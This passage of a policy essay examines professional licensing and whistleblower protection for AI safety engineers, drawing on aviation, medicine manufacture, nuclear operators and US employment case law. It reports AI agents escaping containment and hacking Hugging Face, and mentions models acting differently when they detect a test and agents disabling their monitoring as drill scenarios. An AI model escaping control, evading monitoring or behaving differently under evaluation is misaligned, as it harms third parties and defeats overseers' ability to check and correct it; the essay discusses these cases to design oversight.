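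The FAA did not always provide strong support either. In its own survey, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee complained that companies "keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organization replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. But the committee also found several cases where senior FAA officials overruled their own experts in ways that favored Boeing.

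The agency was also slow to remove bad representatives. Under the older system, it had concerns about one engineer's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001.

### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020, Congress partly removed companies' power to choose their unit members. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, a company that designs aircraft or their main components can still nominate people, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member individually. It has 30 days to decide. Nominees need suitable technical knowledge, good character and no recent record of serious enforcement action. The FAA may not delegate this approval to the company.

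The FAA may let a nominee start work while it considers the application. If it then rejects the nominee, it must review every decision that person made in the meantime. The law also required a review of existing unit members at makers of large aircraft, to see whether they met the new minimum qualifications.

The FAA can cancel its approval of a unit member at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. The member can appeal within the agency but not to a court. This makes it easier to remove a member who serves the company's interests, but it would also make it easy for a timid or politically motivated FAA to remove one for being too careful.

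A separate provision of the U.S. Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, protects unit members from their employer. It makes it illegal for any supervisor at a company that builds large aircraft to interfere with a member's work for the FAA, and a supervisor who does so is personally liable for a fine. Interference includes "blatant or egregious" behavior, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member improperly. It also includes other duties that conflict with the member's FAA work.

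A manager could therefore be fined for shouting at a unit member the night before a deadline, but probably not for quietly passing that person over for promotion, which is likely to be more common. Members must report interference to an office within the company, which investigates and then sends the report to the FAA with its own findings, so the company writes the first account of its own supervisor's conduct.

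### The Qualified Person in medicine manufacture

The European Union's system for medicines is narrower and simpler. Under the EU medicines code, Directive 2001/83/EC, every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person (QP) at its disposal. A QP must certify each batch before the company can sell it.

A batch might be 200,000 tablets from one production run. The Qualified Person (QP) confirms that the company made and tested them according to EU manufacturing standards and the medicine's marketing authorization, which is the regulator's approval of the product and fixes its ingredients, production process and acceptable test results. The QP records the certification in a register that must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

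QPs rely on production records, laboratory results and supplier audits, and don't usually repeat the tests, but they remain responsible for the certification. EU guidance lets them use some judgment when something unexpected happens. For example, a QP could still certify a batch of tablets after a machine stopped for 20 minutes, if the tablets met every registered specification and an investigation found no harm to their quality. If the tablets contained too little of the active ingredient, the QP would have to refuse, however much the company needed the sale.

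A QP normally needs at least four years of university study in a field such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and two years of experience with a licensed manufacturer. Longer degrees reduce the experience required. Candidates can get this experience at many companies, so no single employer controls entry to the profession.

The manufacturer nominates its QP, and the national authority checks the person's qualifications, though the details vary by country. The company must notify the authority before changing its QP, and must report an unexpected replacement immediately. A QP who moves to another company keeps their qualifications, but the new employer has to nominate them. Some QPs are contractors who serve several small manufacturers, which makes them less dependent on any one company.

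National authorities enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a QP once disciplinary proceedings begin. The directive does not prohibit managers from pressuring a QP, or a company with several QPs from asking another after one refuses to certify a batch. A QP's main protection is that the company cannot legally sell the batch without a certificate.

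### How the three compare

The table describes operators under the older reactor rules and aviation unit members under the 2020 law.

| | US reactor operator | US aviation unit member | EU Qualified Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the authorization? | The NRC, at the employer's request | The FAA, from the company's nominees | The national authority accepts the company's nominee |
| Who pays the holder? | The plant's owner | The aircraft company or its supplier | The manufacturer, as an employee or contractor |
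| Does it survive a change of employer? | No, though recent experience may replace a new exam | No, a new company must apply again | The qualifications do, but the new employer must nominate the person |
| Who can withdraw it? | The NRC can revoke it; the employer can end it by dismissal or by declaring it unnecessary | The FAA, for any reason and without court review; the company can also end the person's role | The authority can suspend the person; the company can name someone else |
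| What shields the holder from interference? | Regulator-approved limits, required staffing and separate laws against retaliation | Fines for supervisors who interfere | The ban on selling a batch without certification |

None of these authorizations fully carries over when the holder changes employers. A credential that the employer can't take away would be useful, but reactor operators have authority on the job without one. They have it because the plant can't run without them, replacements take time to qualify, and managers can't change the operating limits.

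The number of holders also affects how much weight one holder's objection carries. A plant needs operators licensed for that particular reactor, and a small medicine manufacturer may have only one QP. A company with 1,500 unit members has far more people to turn to if one objects.

A QP can refuse a weak batch by citing a limit set in advance, but such limits work best for familiar dangers. Boeing's staff could look at a surprising test result, see that it broke no requirement and move on. An AI safety engineer will often be in the same position, because a new model may fail in a way that nobody thought to set a limit for.

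A license holder's duty should go beyond checking compliance. An engineer who found that a model behaved differently when it detected signs of a test should have to tell the regulator, even if the model had passed every required evaluation. The company could add its explanation but should not decide whether to send the report.

### What an AI developer could borrow

The nuclear rule that ties a license to one plant would be too rigid for AI. A reactor may run for decades with much the same design, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times during a six-year license. But the reason for the rule still applies, because general skill isn't enough. An engineer who has tested one company's agents still has to learn another company's tools, logs and safeguards.

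A regime for AI could require two authorizations. An independent board would grant a personal license for general competence, which engineers would keep when changing employers. To sign for a particular family of models, they would also have to show that they could use the developer's testing system and understood the main changes since the last model. This second authorization could lapse when the engineer left the developer, as a reactor operator's does. Renewing it might take a few days for a modest update and several weeks for a model with major new abilities.

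Annual operating tests would carry over well to AI safety engineering. Examiners could stage the theft of a model's weights or an agent's attempt to disable its monitoring, and watch how the licensed engineer responds. A simulator that a candidate uses in place of a reactor must reflect the plant's most recent load of fuel, and a drill for AI engineers should likewise use the latest model or something very close to it. The developer could help build the drill, but because it has a conflict of interest, an outside examiner should choose the scenario and grade the result.

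The NRC's rule on regular shifts would suit release decisions less well, because these may come only a few times a year. A board could instead require engineers to take part in one full evaluation every six months, and anyone who missed it would have to do supervised work. This requirement would also address managers and researchers who kept a license but were no longer familiar with the testing.

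The best feature to copy from aviation is the FAA's individual approval of each unit member. The frontier AI industry is small enough for a regulator to do this properly. If five developers each had 20 people entitled to sign, an office with ten specialists would have one for every ten signers. Each specialist could speak regularly to the same people without going through their managers, as FAA staff did with the old engineering representatives. The hard part would be hiring ten people who understood frontier models well enough to challenge the developers.

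The ban on interference is worth copying too, but it should be broadened to cover a cut in pay or a loss of access to the model if the company intended it to influence a safety decision. The engineer should be able to report interference directly to the regulator. An engineer who lost the regulator's approval should also be able to challenge the decision in court. The government might want a model released quickly for its own use, and an engineer who opposed the release would then need protection from the regulator as well as from the employer.

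Employers could report departures to the regulator at little cost. Under Part 53, the owner of a plant with individually licensed operators must tell the NRC within 30 days when it terminates an operator or permanently moves one to another job. AI developers could do the same for licensed safety engineers and give the reason, and the regulator could ask the engineer for their account. A notice might not save the engineer's job, but a developer that removed three signers in the month before a launch would have to explain why.

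The QP system is the closest match for a product that changes often, since every batch needs a new certificate. But one batch of tablets should be almost identical to the last, whereas even a small update can change what a model does. QP certification would therefore work only for updates within limits justified in an earlier safety case. Suppose the safety case for a model allowed its filters to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests in a standard test. After a routine update, the engineer could check that the filters still met this limit, review any unexpected results and certify the new version the same day. An update that added a new tool or clearly increased the model's abilities would still need a full safety case.

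## Whether a license protects an engineer who refuses or reports

A ban on interference can help an engineer who still has the job, but one whom the company has already dismissed has to rely on employment law, which in the United States generally favors the employer. Most American employees work at will, meaning the employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract says otherwise.

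Courts in many states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. For example, a company may not fire someone for serving on a jury or refusing to help fix prices, and an employee who proves that it did can win damages.

A license could widen this exception. License holders must follow their profession's rules. If a court accepts one of those rules as public policy, an employer that fires someone for obeying it may have to pay. Some courts have accepted such rules, but one decided that a man's license left him with less protection than an ordinary employee has.

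### Three engineers at BART

American engineers tried to establish a similar principle in the 1970s, after a dispute at the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new commuter railway around San Francisco. Holger Hjortsvang, a BART systems engineer, wrote five memos criticizing the equipment Westinghouse was supplying to drive the trains automatically. He predicted that in full operation a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average, according to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Blankenzee, a programmer, raised similar concerns and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer, complained that nobody was properly supervising the installation and testing.

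In late 1971 the three engineers went over their managers' heads to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Helix told the press about the problems and got the board to discuss them at a public meeting, where it backed the managers ten to two. The managers then worked out who had talked to Helix. In March 1972 they told the three to resign or be fired, and fired them when they refused. According to Friedlander's *Case Three Engineers vs BART*, BART gave no written reasons, but Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty.

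That October, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a short circuit made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. It crashed at Fremont station and injured a few people. Several investigations later broadly confirmed what the engineers had said.

Unger notes in *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* that Bruder was a licensed professional engineer, but the license didn't save his job. The California Society of Professional Engineers helped him by investigating and sending a critical report to the state senate. BART's senior managers refused to meet the society. By the end of 1972 it had largely dropped the case, apparently because some of its members worked for the firms building the railway. Anderson (1974) concluded in *Ethical professionals without support* that engineering societies probably could not protect members who acted on their ethics.

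The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, filed a brief in the case. IEEE took no position on the facts but asked the court to treat every engineer's employment contract as including an unwritten promise to protect public safety. An employer that fired an engineer for keeping that promise would then be in breach of contract.

The court never ruled on this idea, because the engineers soon settled for a reported $75,000, less than a tenth of what they had asked for. They were short of money, and they had damaged their own case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. They took one to two years to re-establish their careers.

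IEEE set up a procedure in 1978 for members who suffered retaliation for following its code of ethics. In a later complaint, ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics and Gaps*, a member accused IEEE of restricting this support. The member counted three major cases before 2005 in which IEEE helped, all after the employer had fired the engineer. A society's brief may improve a settlement, but the society can't reinstate an engineer.

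### When a professional code counts as public policy

Five years after the settlement, the Supreme Court of New Jersey did rule on whether professional ethics could protect an employee, in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). Grace Pierce, a physician, was working on a liquid diarrhea drug for infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained saccharin, which some researchers suspected was harmful. Her team had agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the American market, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. But after an apparent instruction from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula.

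Pierce said that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned because she believed the company was demoting her. The court assumed for the sake of argument that she had lost her job because of the dispute.

The court held that an employee can sue over a dismissal that is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy", and that a professional code can sometimes provide that mandate. But it ruled against Pierce, saying that the oath's promise to do no harm was too general and that the company could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the trials. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial rather than dangerous. The majority thought "chaos would result" if any one doctor's conscience could decide whether a research project continued.

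Justice Pashman dissented, pointing to more detailed codes, such as the Declaration of Helsinki on medical experiments, and to a state law that let the medical board revoke a license for gross malpractice. He thought Pierce should have been allowed to prove at trial that her employer had punished her for following these rules. The majority replied that she had not relied on them.

An AI safety engineer who wants another month of testing would be in much the same position as Pierce, since a rule against harming the public doesn't specify how long to test. But the developer's case would be weaker than Ortho's in one respect, because no American agency has to approve a frontier model before release, so a court could not assume that a regulator would catch a bad decision.

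A more specific rule supported Diana Mariani, a licensed accountant at Colorado's Blue Cross and Blue Shield. She objected to several of the insurer's practices, saying, for example, that it had lowered the fees it charged a related company to make that company look profitable. She also said her supervisor had threatened to fire her if she couldn't put figures on the benefits of a proposed merger. The insurer dismissed her in 1991, saying it had eliminated her job in a restructuring.

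Colorado's accountancy board has a rule, Rule 7.3, that forbids accountants to misrepresent facts knowingly or to subordinate their judgment to others. In *Rocky Mountain Hosp. and Medical Service v. Mariani* (1996), the Colorado Supreme Court accepted the rule as a source of public policy and revived the claim of Mariani, an accountant whom an insurer had dismissed. The trial judge had thrown out her claim before it reached the jury. The decision didn't establish why the insurer dismissed her, because the court had to view the evidence in her favor at that stage.

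The rule on judgment would be useful to a safety engineer. Pierce wanted the whole project to stop, while an accountant who relies on Rule 7.3 can refuse to endorse figures she doesn't believe. A licensed engineer with a similar rule could refuse to sign a safety case whose evidence she considered too thin, even if other experts found it adequate. The developer might find another signer, but firing the first would be legally risky.

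Donna Jaynes, a nurse, later tried to extend Mariani's victory to a voluntary code. She argued that a Colorado hospital had fired her partly for acting as a patient advocate, as the American Nurses Association's code required. In *Jaynes v. Centura Health Corporation* (2006), the Colorado Court of Appeals rejected her claim because the code came from a private association that had no legal power to discipline her. The accountancy rule in Mariani's case came from a state board and bound every certified accountant in Colorado, and violators could lose their licenses. According to the court, most American jurisdictions that had considered the question accepted that a professional code could support a claim, but most of the codes in those cases also came from government bodies.

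An engineer in Colorado might be able to base a lawsuit on a licensing board's ethics rules. Under the reasoning in Jaynes's case, the same words could give the engineer little help if they appeared only in IEEE's code or the ethics code that Britain's consortium is writing. This difference is probably the best legal argument for a state license over a voluntary certificate.

### New York's narrow exception

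New York's highest court has been much less willing to help dismissed employees. Its decision in Wieder v. Skala (1992) concerned Wieder, a lawyer at a New York City firm. A colleague had neglected Wieder's apartment purchase and lied about it. The partners admitted knowing that the colleague was a "pathological liar" but would not report him, although the profession's disciplinary rules required it. Wieder insisted until they did. They fired Wieder three months later, a few days after he filed papers in the firm's most important case.

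The court allowed Wieder to sue for breach of contract, reasoning that a law firm that hires a lawyer implicitly agrees that both will follow the profession's rules. This is close to what IEEE had proposed for engineers. But the court refused to recognize a separate claim for wrongful dismissal, leaving that to the legislature, and it stressed that practicing law was the only purpose of Wieder's job. In *Wieder v. Skala* (2000), the New York Appellate Division upheld a judge's refusal to let him seek punitive damages. Later claims based on his victory have "fared less well" in the state, according to New York Legal Ethics.

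One of those later claims came from Joseph Sullivan, a hedge fund's chief compliance officer, whose work resembled a safety engineer's. He had a legal duty to make sure the fund followed securities law. He said it fired him days after he confronted its chief executive about trades that took advantage of clients. New York's highest court ruled against him in 2012. It reasoned that, unlike Wieder, he did not work in a firm whose members all belonged to one self-regulating profession, and that compliance was only one of his five job titles. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting, warned that compliance officers would learn from the decision to stay quiet if they wanted to keep their jobs.

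A licensed safety engineer would have a somewhat stronger case than Sullivan, because the engineer could cite a professional code and would often have no other job at the company. But an AI developer's business is building and selling models, and most of its managers would not hold the license, so a New York court could easily decide that the developer had never agreed to run its business by the engineers' code.

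### The lawyer whose license cost him his claim

Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer at Gambro, an Illinois company that distributed kidney dialysis equipment. In 1985 Gambro's German affiliate warned that a shipment of blood filters did not perform as labeled and could put patients at risk. Balla told Gambro's president to reject the shipment, and the president did. A week later the president changed his mind and planned to sell the filters to a customer who "buys only on price". Balla said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. Gambro fired him in September, and the next day he went to the FDA, which seized the filters.

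In *Balla v. Gambro, Inc.* (1991), the Supreme Court of Illinois accepted that Gambro appeared to have fired Balla for trying to protect the public, which would normally be enough for a claim. But it ruled that he could not sue because he was the company's lawyer. Professional rules already required him to report a client's plan to do something that would kill or seriously injure people, so the court saw no need to protect his job as well. It also feared that companies would stop confiding in their lawyers if such suits were allowed, and thought a client should not have to pay for its lawyer's compliance with ethical rules.

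Balla had also been Gambro's manager of regulatory affairs, a job his predecessor had done without a law license. He argued that he had learned about the filters in that role and should have an ordinary employee's rights. The court found that he had acted as a lawyer throughout.

Justice Freeman answered in dissent that lawyers are as human as anyone else and have families to support. A duty to speak does not make people speak if they may lose their income by speaking. He is surely right, and the objection applies to engineers too. Other courts have disagreed with the majority. A federal appeals court declined to follow it in Kachmar v. SunGard (1997), according to ACC, the in-house lawyers' association.

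Much of the reasoning in Balla's case depends on the special trust between lawyer and client, which an engineer does not have with a developer. But if Illinois ever licensed safety engineers and required them to report dangers, a developer there could more easily use the argument that a duty to report makes protection unnecessary. The legislature could prevent this by stating that the duty does not take away any of an engineer's rights as an employee.

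### Whistleblower laws for AI

A statute can protect safety engineers without relying on a judge's view of their profession. California's SB 53 protects covered employees, the staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, whether or not they have a license. It does not cover contractors or, for example, a sales manager who learns of a danger. However, California's older whistleblower law protects employees generally when they report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

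Under the text in AGORA's archive, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who had reasonable cause to believe the report is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

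The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include private testing organizations. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee, because the developer holds most of the records.

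Protecting reports to managers also avoids disputes over whether whistleblower laws cover people who raise concerns as part of their job. Joel Lippman, a physician and vice president at the medical device maker Ethicon, said the company had fired him for repeatedly urging it to recall dangerous products. *NJ Supreme Court to Decide Extent of CEPA Whistleblower Protections* (Kreizman, 2014) describes the dispute over whether New Jersey's law covers such employees. The state's supreme court ruled in 2015 that it does. A court that ruled otherwise would leave safety engineers almost unprotected, since raising concerns is most of what they do.

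In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, with cosponsors from both parties, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would give broader protection. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports to regulators, members of Congress or supervisors about serious dangers from AI, even if nobody had broken a law. A worker who won a case could get the job back with double back pay. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025.

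### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. That summer the company's AI agents had escaped containment and hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. METR is a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

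The researchers gave their accounts publicly on October 8. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

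Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to suggest that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied it. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

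OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. It also referred to "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers' letter did not describe. The company said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns and never fired anyone for that. It declined to give details, saying it generally kept employment matters private. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

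In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its staff talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi. Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI but accepted that it might have good reasons it could not easily share.

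The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers have given more detail, but they can only describe what the company told them. OpenAI knows what its investigation found but has published almost none of it. Both accounts could be partly true if the company enforced a real rule more strictly against people whose views it disliked.

### How a license, a code or a statute would apply

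If the three researchers are right that OpenAI used the rules on sensitive information as an excuse to dismiss them, a license alone would not have prevented the dismissals. The researchers would have kept their credentials, which might have helped them find work, and OpenAI would have had three fewer people to sign off on a release. If OpenAI had also been required to send a regulator its reasons for dismissing a licensed engineer, it would at least have had to commit to those reasons in writing.

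A code would have helped if it had come from a state licensing board and required engineers to answer a recognized evaluator's questions about an incident fully and truthfully. If OpenAI fired Korbak for giving METR such an answer, he could argue, as Mariani did, that the company had punished him for following a rule with the force of public policy. His warnings about monitoring would be harder to protect because they concerned the direction of research, and a court might see them as a difference of expert opinion, like Pierce's.

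SB 53 would do almost the opposite. Korbak's team and duties suggest that he was a covered employee. His internal warnings could qualify for protection if they went to the right people and described a specific and substantial danger, though OpenAI might argue that they were too general. What he told METR would not qualify, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. His best argument would therefore be that the complaint about METR was a pretext. If he could show that his warnings contributed to his firing, OpenAI would have to present strong evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

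If OpenAI's account is right and the three repeatedly mishandled sensitive information, neither a license nor SB 53 should save their jobs. A duty to answer an evaluator's questions does not entitle an engineer to send the evaluator unrelated secrets, and no plausible duty to disclose covers looking through an executive's email. A licensing board with a confidentiality rule might discipline them. The company would still benefit from having to explain itself to a regulator in confidence, because its remaining staff would trust an independent finding in its favor more than a short statement on social media.

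A third possibility is that the researchers shared information that METR needed but OpenAI had not approved. No credential can resolve such a case unless someone has decided in advance what the engineer may share. Before an investigation starts, the developer and the evaluator could agree on a written list of records the engineer may share and name someone to settle disputes within a day or two. The list would protect engineers who followed it and make it hard for anyone who ignored it to claim confusion.

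### Trade secrets and the duty to warn

AI developers have good reasons to keep some of their safety work confidential. An evaluation file may describe a way around the filters or a weakness in the company's security, and publishing it could cause the harm the engineer wants to prevent. Some of the information is also commercially valuable to competitors.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, or reports of a danger that breaks no law. The second gap is serious because AI developers mostly set their own safety thresholds.

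A profession can combine secrecy with a duty to warn. In Balla's time, Illinois required lawyers to keep their clients' secrets but also to reveal what was necessary to prevent an act that would cause death or serious injury. This rule worked for blood filters because anyone could see that a filter that doesn't clean the blood will hurt the patient.

The dangers of frontier AI are much less certain. If engineers had to report only what would definitely kill people, they would almost never report anything, but if they had to report whatever might, they could end up reporting every release. In a post quoted by thezvi, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Someone with that view could sincerely consider most of a developer's research reportable, while a colleague might see nothing to report.

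A licensing board could avoid much of this problem by tying the duty to facts instead of predictions. Engineers would have to tell the regulator if, for example, the company:

- left a failed test out of the safety case
- moved a danger threshold after seeing the results
- told an evaluator that it had tested a different version of the model
- decided not to report an incident that met the legal definition

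Two engineers who disagree completely about the future of AI could still agree on whether any of these things had happened. An engineer would report to the regulator in confidence, and so would not have to choose between staying silent and going to the press. The regulator would need staff who could protect the files, since a leak from its office would be as damaging as one from the company.

For general worries about a company's direction, the board could permit a confidential report without requiring one. Engineers would then decide for themselves whether to report some serious dangers. But requiring them to report every worry would overwhelm the regulator with reports, and the developer could show that almost any critic had failed to make a required report.

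### Using the license against its holder

Sharma argues that a license helps engineers resist bad orders. A license also gives them something else to lose. Wieder risked his job if he reported his colleague and his law license if he didn't. An unlicensed employee in the same office would have risked only the job.

A profession's rules can also hurt people who try to help a whistleblower. In November 1972, some officers of the California Society of Professional Engineers brought ethics charges against one of the society's local chapters over its investigation of BART. They relied on a provision against criticizing other engineers. One of them was the society's president, William Jones, who had asked the chapter's members to look into the matter. The society's board rejected the charges and praised the chapter, but volunteers who had correctly identified a danger to the public still had to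 defend themselves to their own profession.

A licensing board would raise the stakes, because a developer that had just fired an engineer for mishandling information could send the same accusation to the board. The engineer would then be looking for work while paying a lawyer and explaining an open investigation to every possible employer. The complaint could do a lot of damage even if the board eventually dismissed it. If most of the board's experts came from a handful of developers, the engineer might reasonably doubt that they would be fair.

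On the other hand, a hearing might be the engineer's best chance to see the evidence. BART never explained the firings to its engineers, and Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details. A board could require the company to identify what information the engineer allegedly shared, who received it and which rule this broke, and could examine sensitive records in private. An engineer who had done nothing wrong might end up with a stronger reputation than after a confidential settlement.

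How the board treats disclosures would largely determine whether the process helps or hurts engineers. The board could accept a truthful report to the regulator, or answers to an evaluator within an agreed scope, as a complete defense to a charge of breaching confidentiality. It should still be able to discipline someone who posted a model's weights online or made up a test result. No board should require engineers to report their employers until the law protects those who do, because otherwise the most conscientious engineers would be the first to lose their jobs.

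## License renewal and continuing education

A licensing board also has to set the terms for renewing a license. Most professions require a set number of hours of continuing education in each renewal period, and a few retest license holders. The choice matters a great deal in AI safety because an engineer's knowledge of the models can go out of date within months.

### What a renewal cycle requires

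NCEES writes the US engineering exams and publishes rules that state boards can adopt or adapt. Its *Model Rules* (2023) make continuing education a condition of renewal, and its *Continuing Professional Competency Standard* (2024) sets the amount. The table compares these rules with IStructE's *Mandatory Reporting of Continuing Professional Development (CPD)* (2026), which applies to members of Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, and ISC2's *Certification Maintenance Handbook*, which covers the CISSP certificate in cybersecurity.

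| | US professional engineer (NCEES) | UK structural engineer (IStructE) | CISSP holder (ISC2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much? | 15 hours each calendar year | 30 hours a year, averaged over three years | 120 credits every three years, usually one per hour |
| Required subjects | 1 hour on ethics | 6 hours on structural safety and 6 on sustainability | 90 credits in the certificate's own subjects |
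| Does ordinary work count? | No | Yes, if the engineer explains what they learned from it | No, but an unusual project can |
| Who checks? | The state board, at renewal or in an audit | The institution, which asks for each member's records every three to five years | ISC2, in random audits |
| What follows a shortfall? | The board can refuse renewal | Reminders, then removal from membership | 90 days to catch up, then suspension, then termination after two years |

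Engineers can earn some of their hours through activities other than study. Under the NCEES rules, a patent or a peer-reviewed paper earns 10 hours, two-thirds of the year's requirement. Teaching a course for the first time earns double credit. IStructE accepts "appropriate TV and radio programmes" but rejects vague entries such as "various seminars".

In the United States, the state board makes the final decision on which courses count. ISC2 approves outside providers but also runs its own courses, and it automatically credits most of its own activities and exempts them from audit. This is convenient for members, but it gives ISC2 an interest in how much learning it requires and where members get it. A board for AI safety engineers should not sell courses that count toward its own renewal requirements.

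Audits mostly check paperwork, such as activity logs and certificates of attendance. Iowa's engineering board picks people to audit at random or after a tip, and it audits each of its own members once per three-year term (Iowa Legislature, 2025). ISC2 accepts a description of up to 250 words when there is no certificate.

Few people lose a credential for failing to meet continuing education requirements. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) reported that 96 percent of the members it audited in 2025 complied and 53 did not. It had removed 17 members after the previous year's audit, but three later sent in their records and will be reinstated (ICE, 2025). The institution planned to audit 5 percent of its qualified members in 2026. If it chose a new random 5 percent every year, about 60 percent of members would go ten years without an audit (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The Engineering Council,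 which oversees ICE and similar institutions, says in its *CPD policy statement* that the aim is to encourage people to learn and "not to police registrants".

That is a reasonable aim for a profession whose members mostly want to do good work. But this kind of audit can only show that an engineer attended a course, not that they paid attention.

The rules for people who return after a break are also lenient. Under the NCEES rules, an engineer with an inactive license has to make up the missed hours, up to a maximum of 30. Under a similar rule, someone who left AI safety in 2021 could return after less than a week of courses without ever having tested an AI agent.

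Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) does not accept a lack of time, or an employer's refusal to pay for courses, as an excuse for falling short on continuing education. This rule would be dangerous at an AI developer, because a manager could get rid of a difficult license holder by keeping that person too busy to renew. To prevent this, the law would have to require the developer to provide the time and money for the courses.

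Regulators also disagree about whether to count hours. APEGA, which licenses engineers in Alberta, has replaced hour reporting with set online modules and a personal competency plan. The Chartered Institute of Building in Britain, by contrast, introduced a minimum of 25 hours a year in January 2026 (CIOB, 2026).

### Does the learning change practice?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's 2021 review *Continuing education meetings and workshops* covers 215 studies with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them physicians. Researchers typically invited some professionals to a course or workshop, then compared how often those who were invited and those who weren't followed a recommended practice.

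The meetings slightly improved compliance with the recommended practice, by a median of 4 percentage points compared with no intervention. For example, a physician who had treated 60 of every 100 patients as recommended would then treat 64 that way. The results varied widely. The middle half fell between 0.3 and 13 points, and the adjusted average was 6.8. Patients' health improved less, by a median of 0.1 points on yes-or-no outcomes. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate and thought more trials of the same kind were unlikely to change the result.

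A renewal rule probably changes behavior less than these meetings did. The meetings taught a particular practice that the researchers wanted people to adopt, while an engineer with 15 hours to fill can choose whatever is nearby, cheap or pleasant. The meetings also tended to have larger effects on simple behaviors than on complex ones, and much of a safety engineer's work is complex. Feedback and goal-setting were associated with better results. The evidence was too weak for the reviewers to tell whether interactive workshops work better than lectures.

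Two studies in one 2014 issue of the medical journal JAMA examined recertification as a whole. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies US internists, stopped granting lifelong certificates in 1990. Internists who qualified later had to complete a ten-year maintenance program, while those already certified kept their certificates for life.

Bradley Gray and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment in *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014). They compared 956 internists who first certified in 1991, and so had to recertify in 2001, with 974 who certified in 1989 and did not have to. The two groups were close in age and treated similar Medicare patients. If recertification made physicians better, fewer patients of the 1991 group should have been hospitalized for conditions that good outpatient care can often prevent.

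The yearly rate of such hospital stays rose about equally in both groups, from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients in the group that had to recertify and from 37.0 to 61.4 in the other. After adjustment, the difference in growth was 0.1, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.9. Costs grew more slowly in the recertified group, by $167 per patient per year, or about 2.5 percent of the average cost. The savings are a benefit if they came from fewer needless tests, but patients were no healthier by the study's main measure.

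In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 whose certificates had no expiry date. The internists worked at four medical centers for veterans and together cared for about 68,000 patients. The study found no significant difference between the two groups on any of ten measures, such as controlling blood pressure and screening for colorectal cancer.

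The study by Hayes and colleagues is the weaker of the two. It had few physicians, and some of its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. The veterans' hospitals also tracked these measures, which may have kept both groups up to standard. Gray's study is much better designed, and its confidence interval makes a large effect on hospital stays unlikely. A board could not cite either study as proof that recertification protects the public, though neither shows that recertification is useless.

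### Testing people again

American physicians used to take a board exam every six to ten years, but all 24 boards in the main national association are moving to much more frequent assessment, according to Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*. The American Board of Internal Medicine's version has up to 30 open-book questions every quarter. Physicians immediately learn whether each answer was right and why, and the board decides after five years whether they pass.

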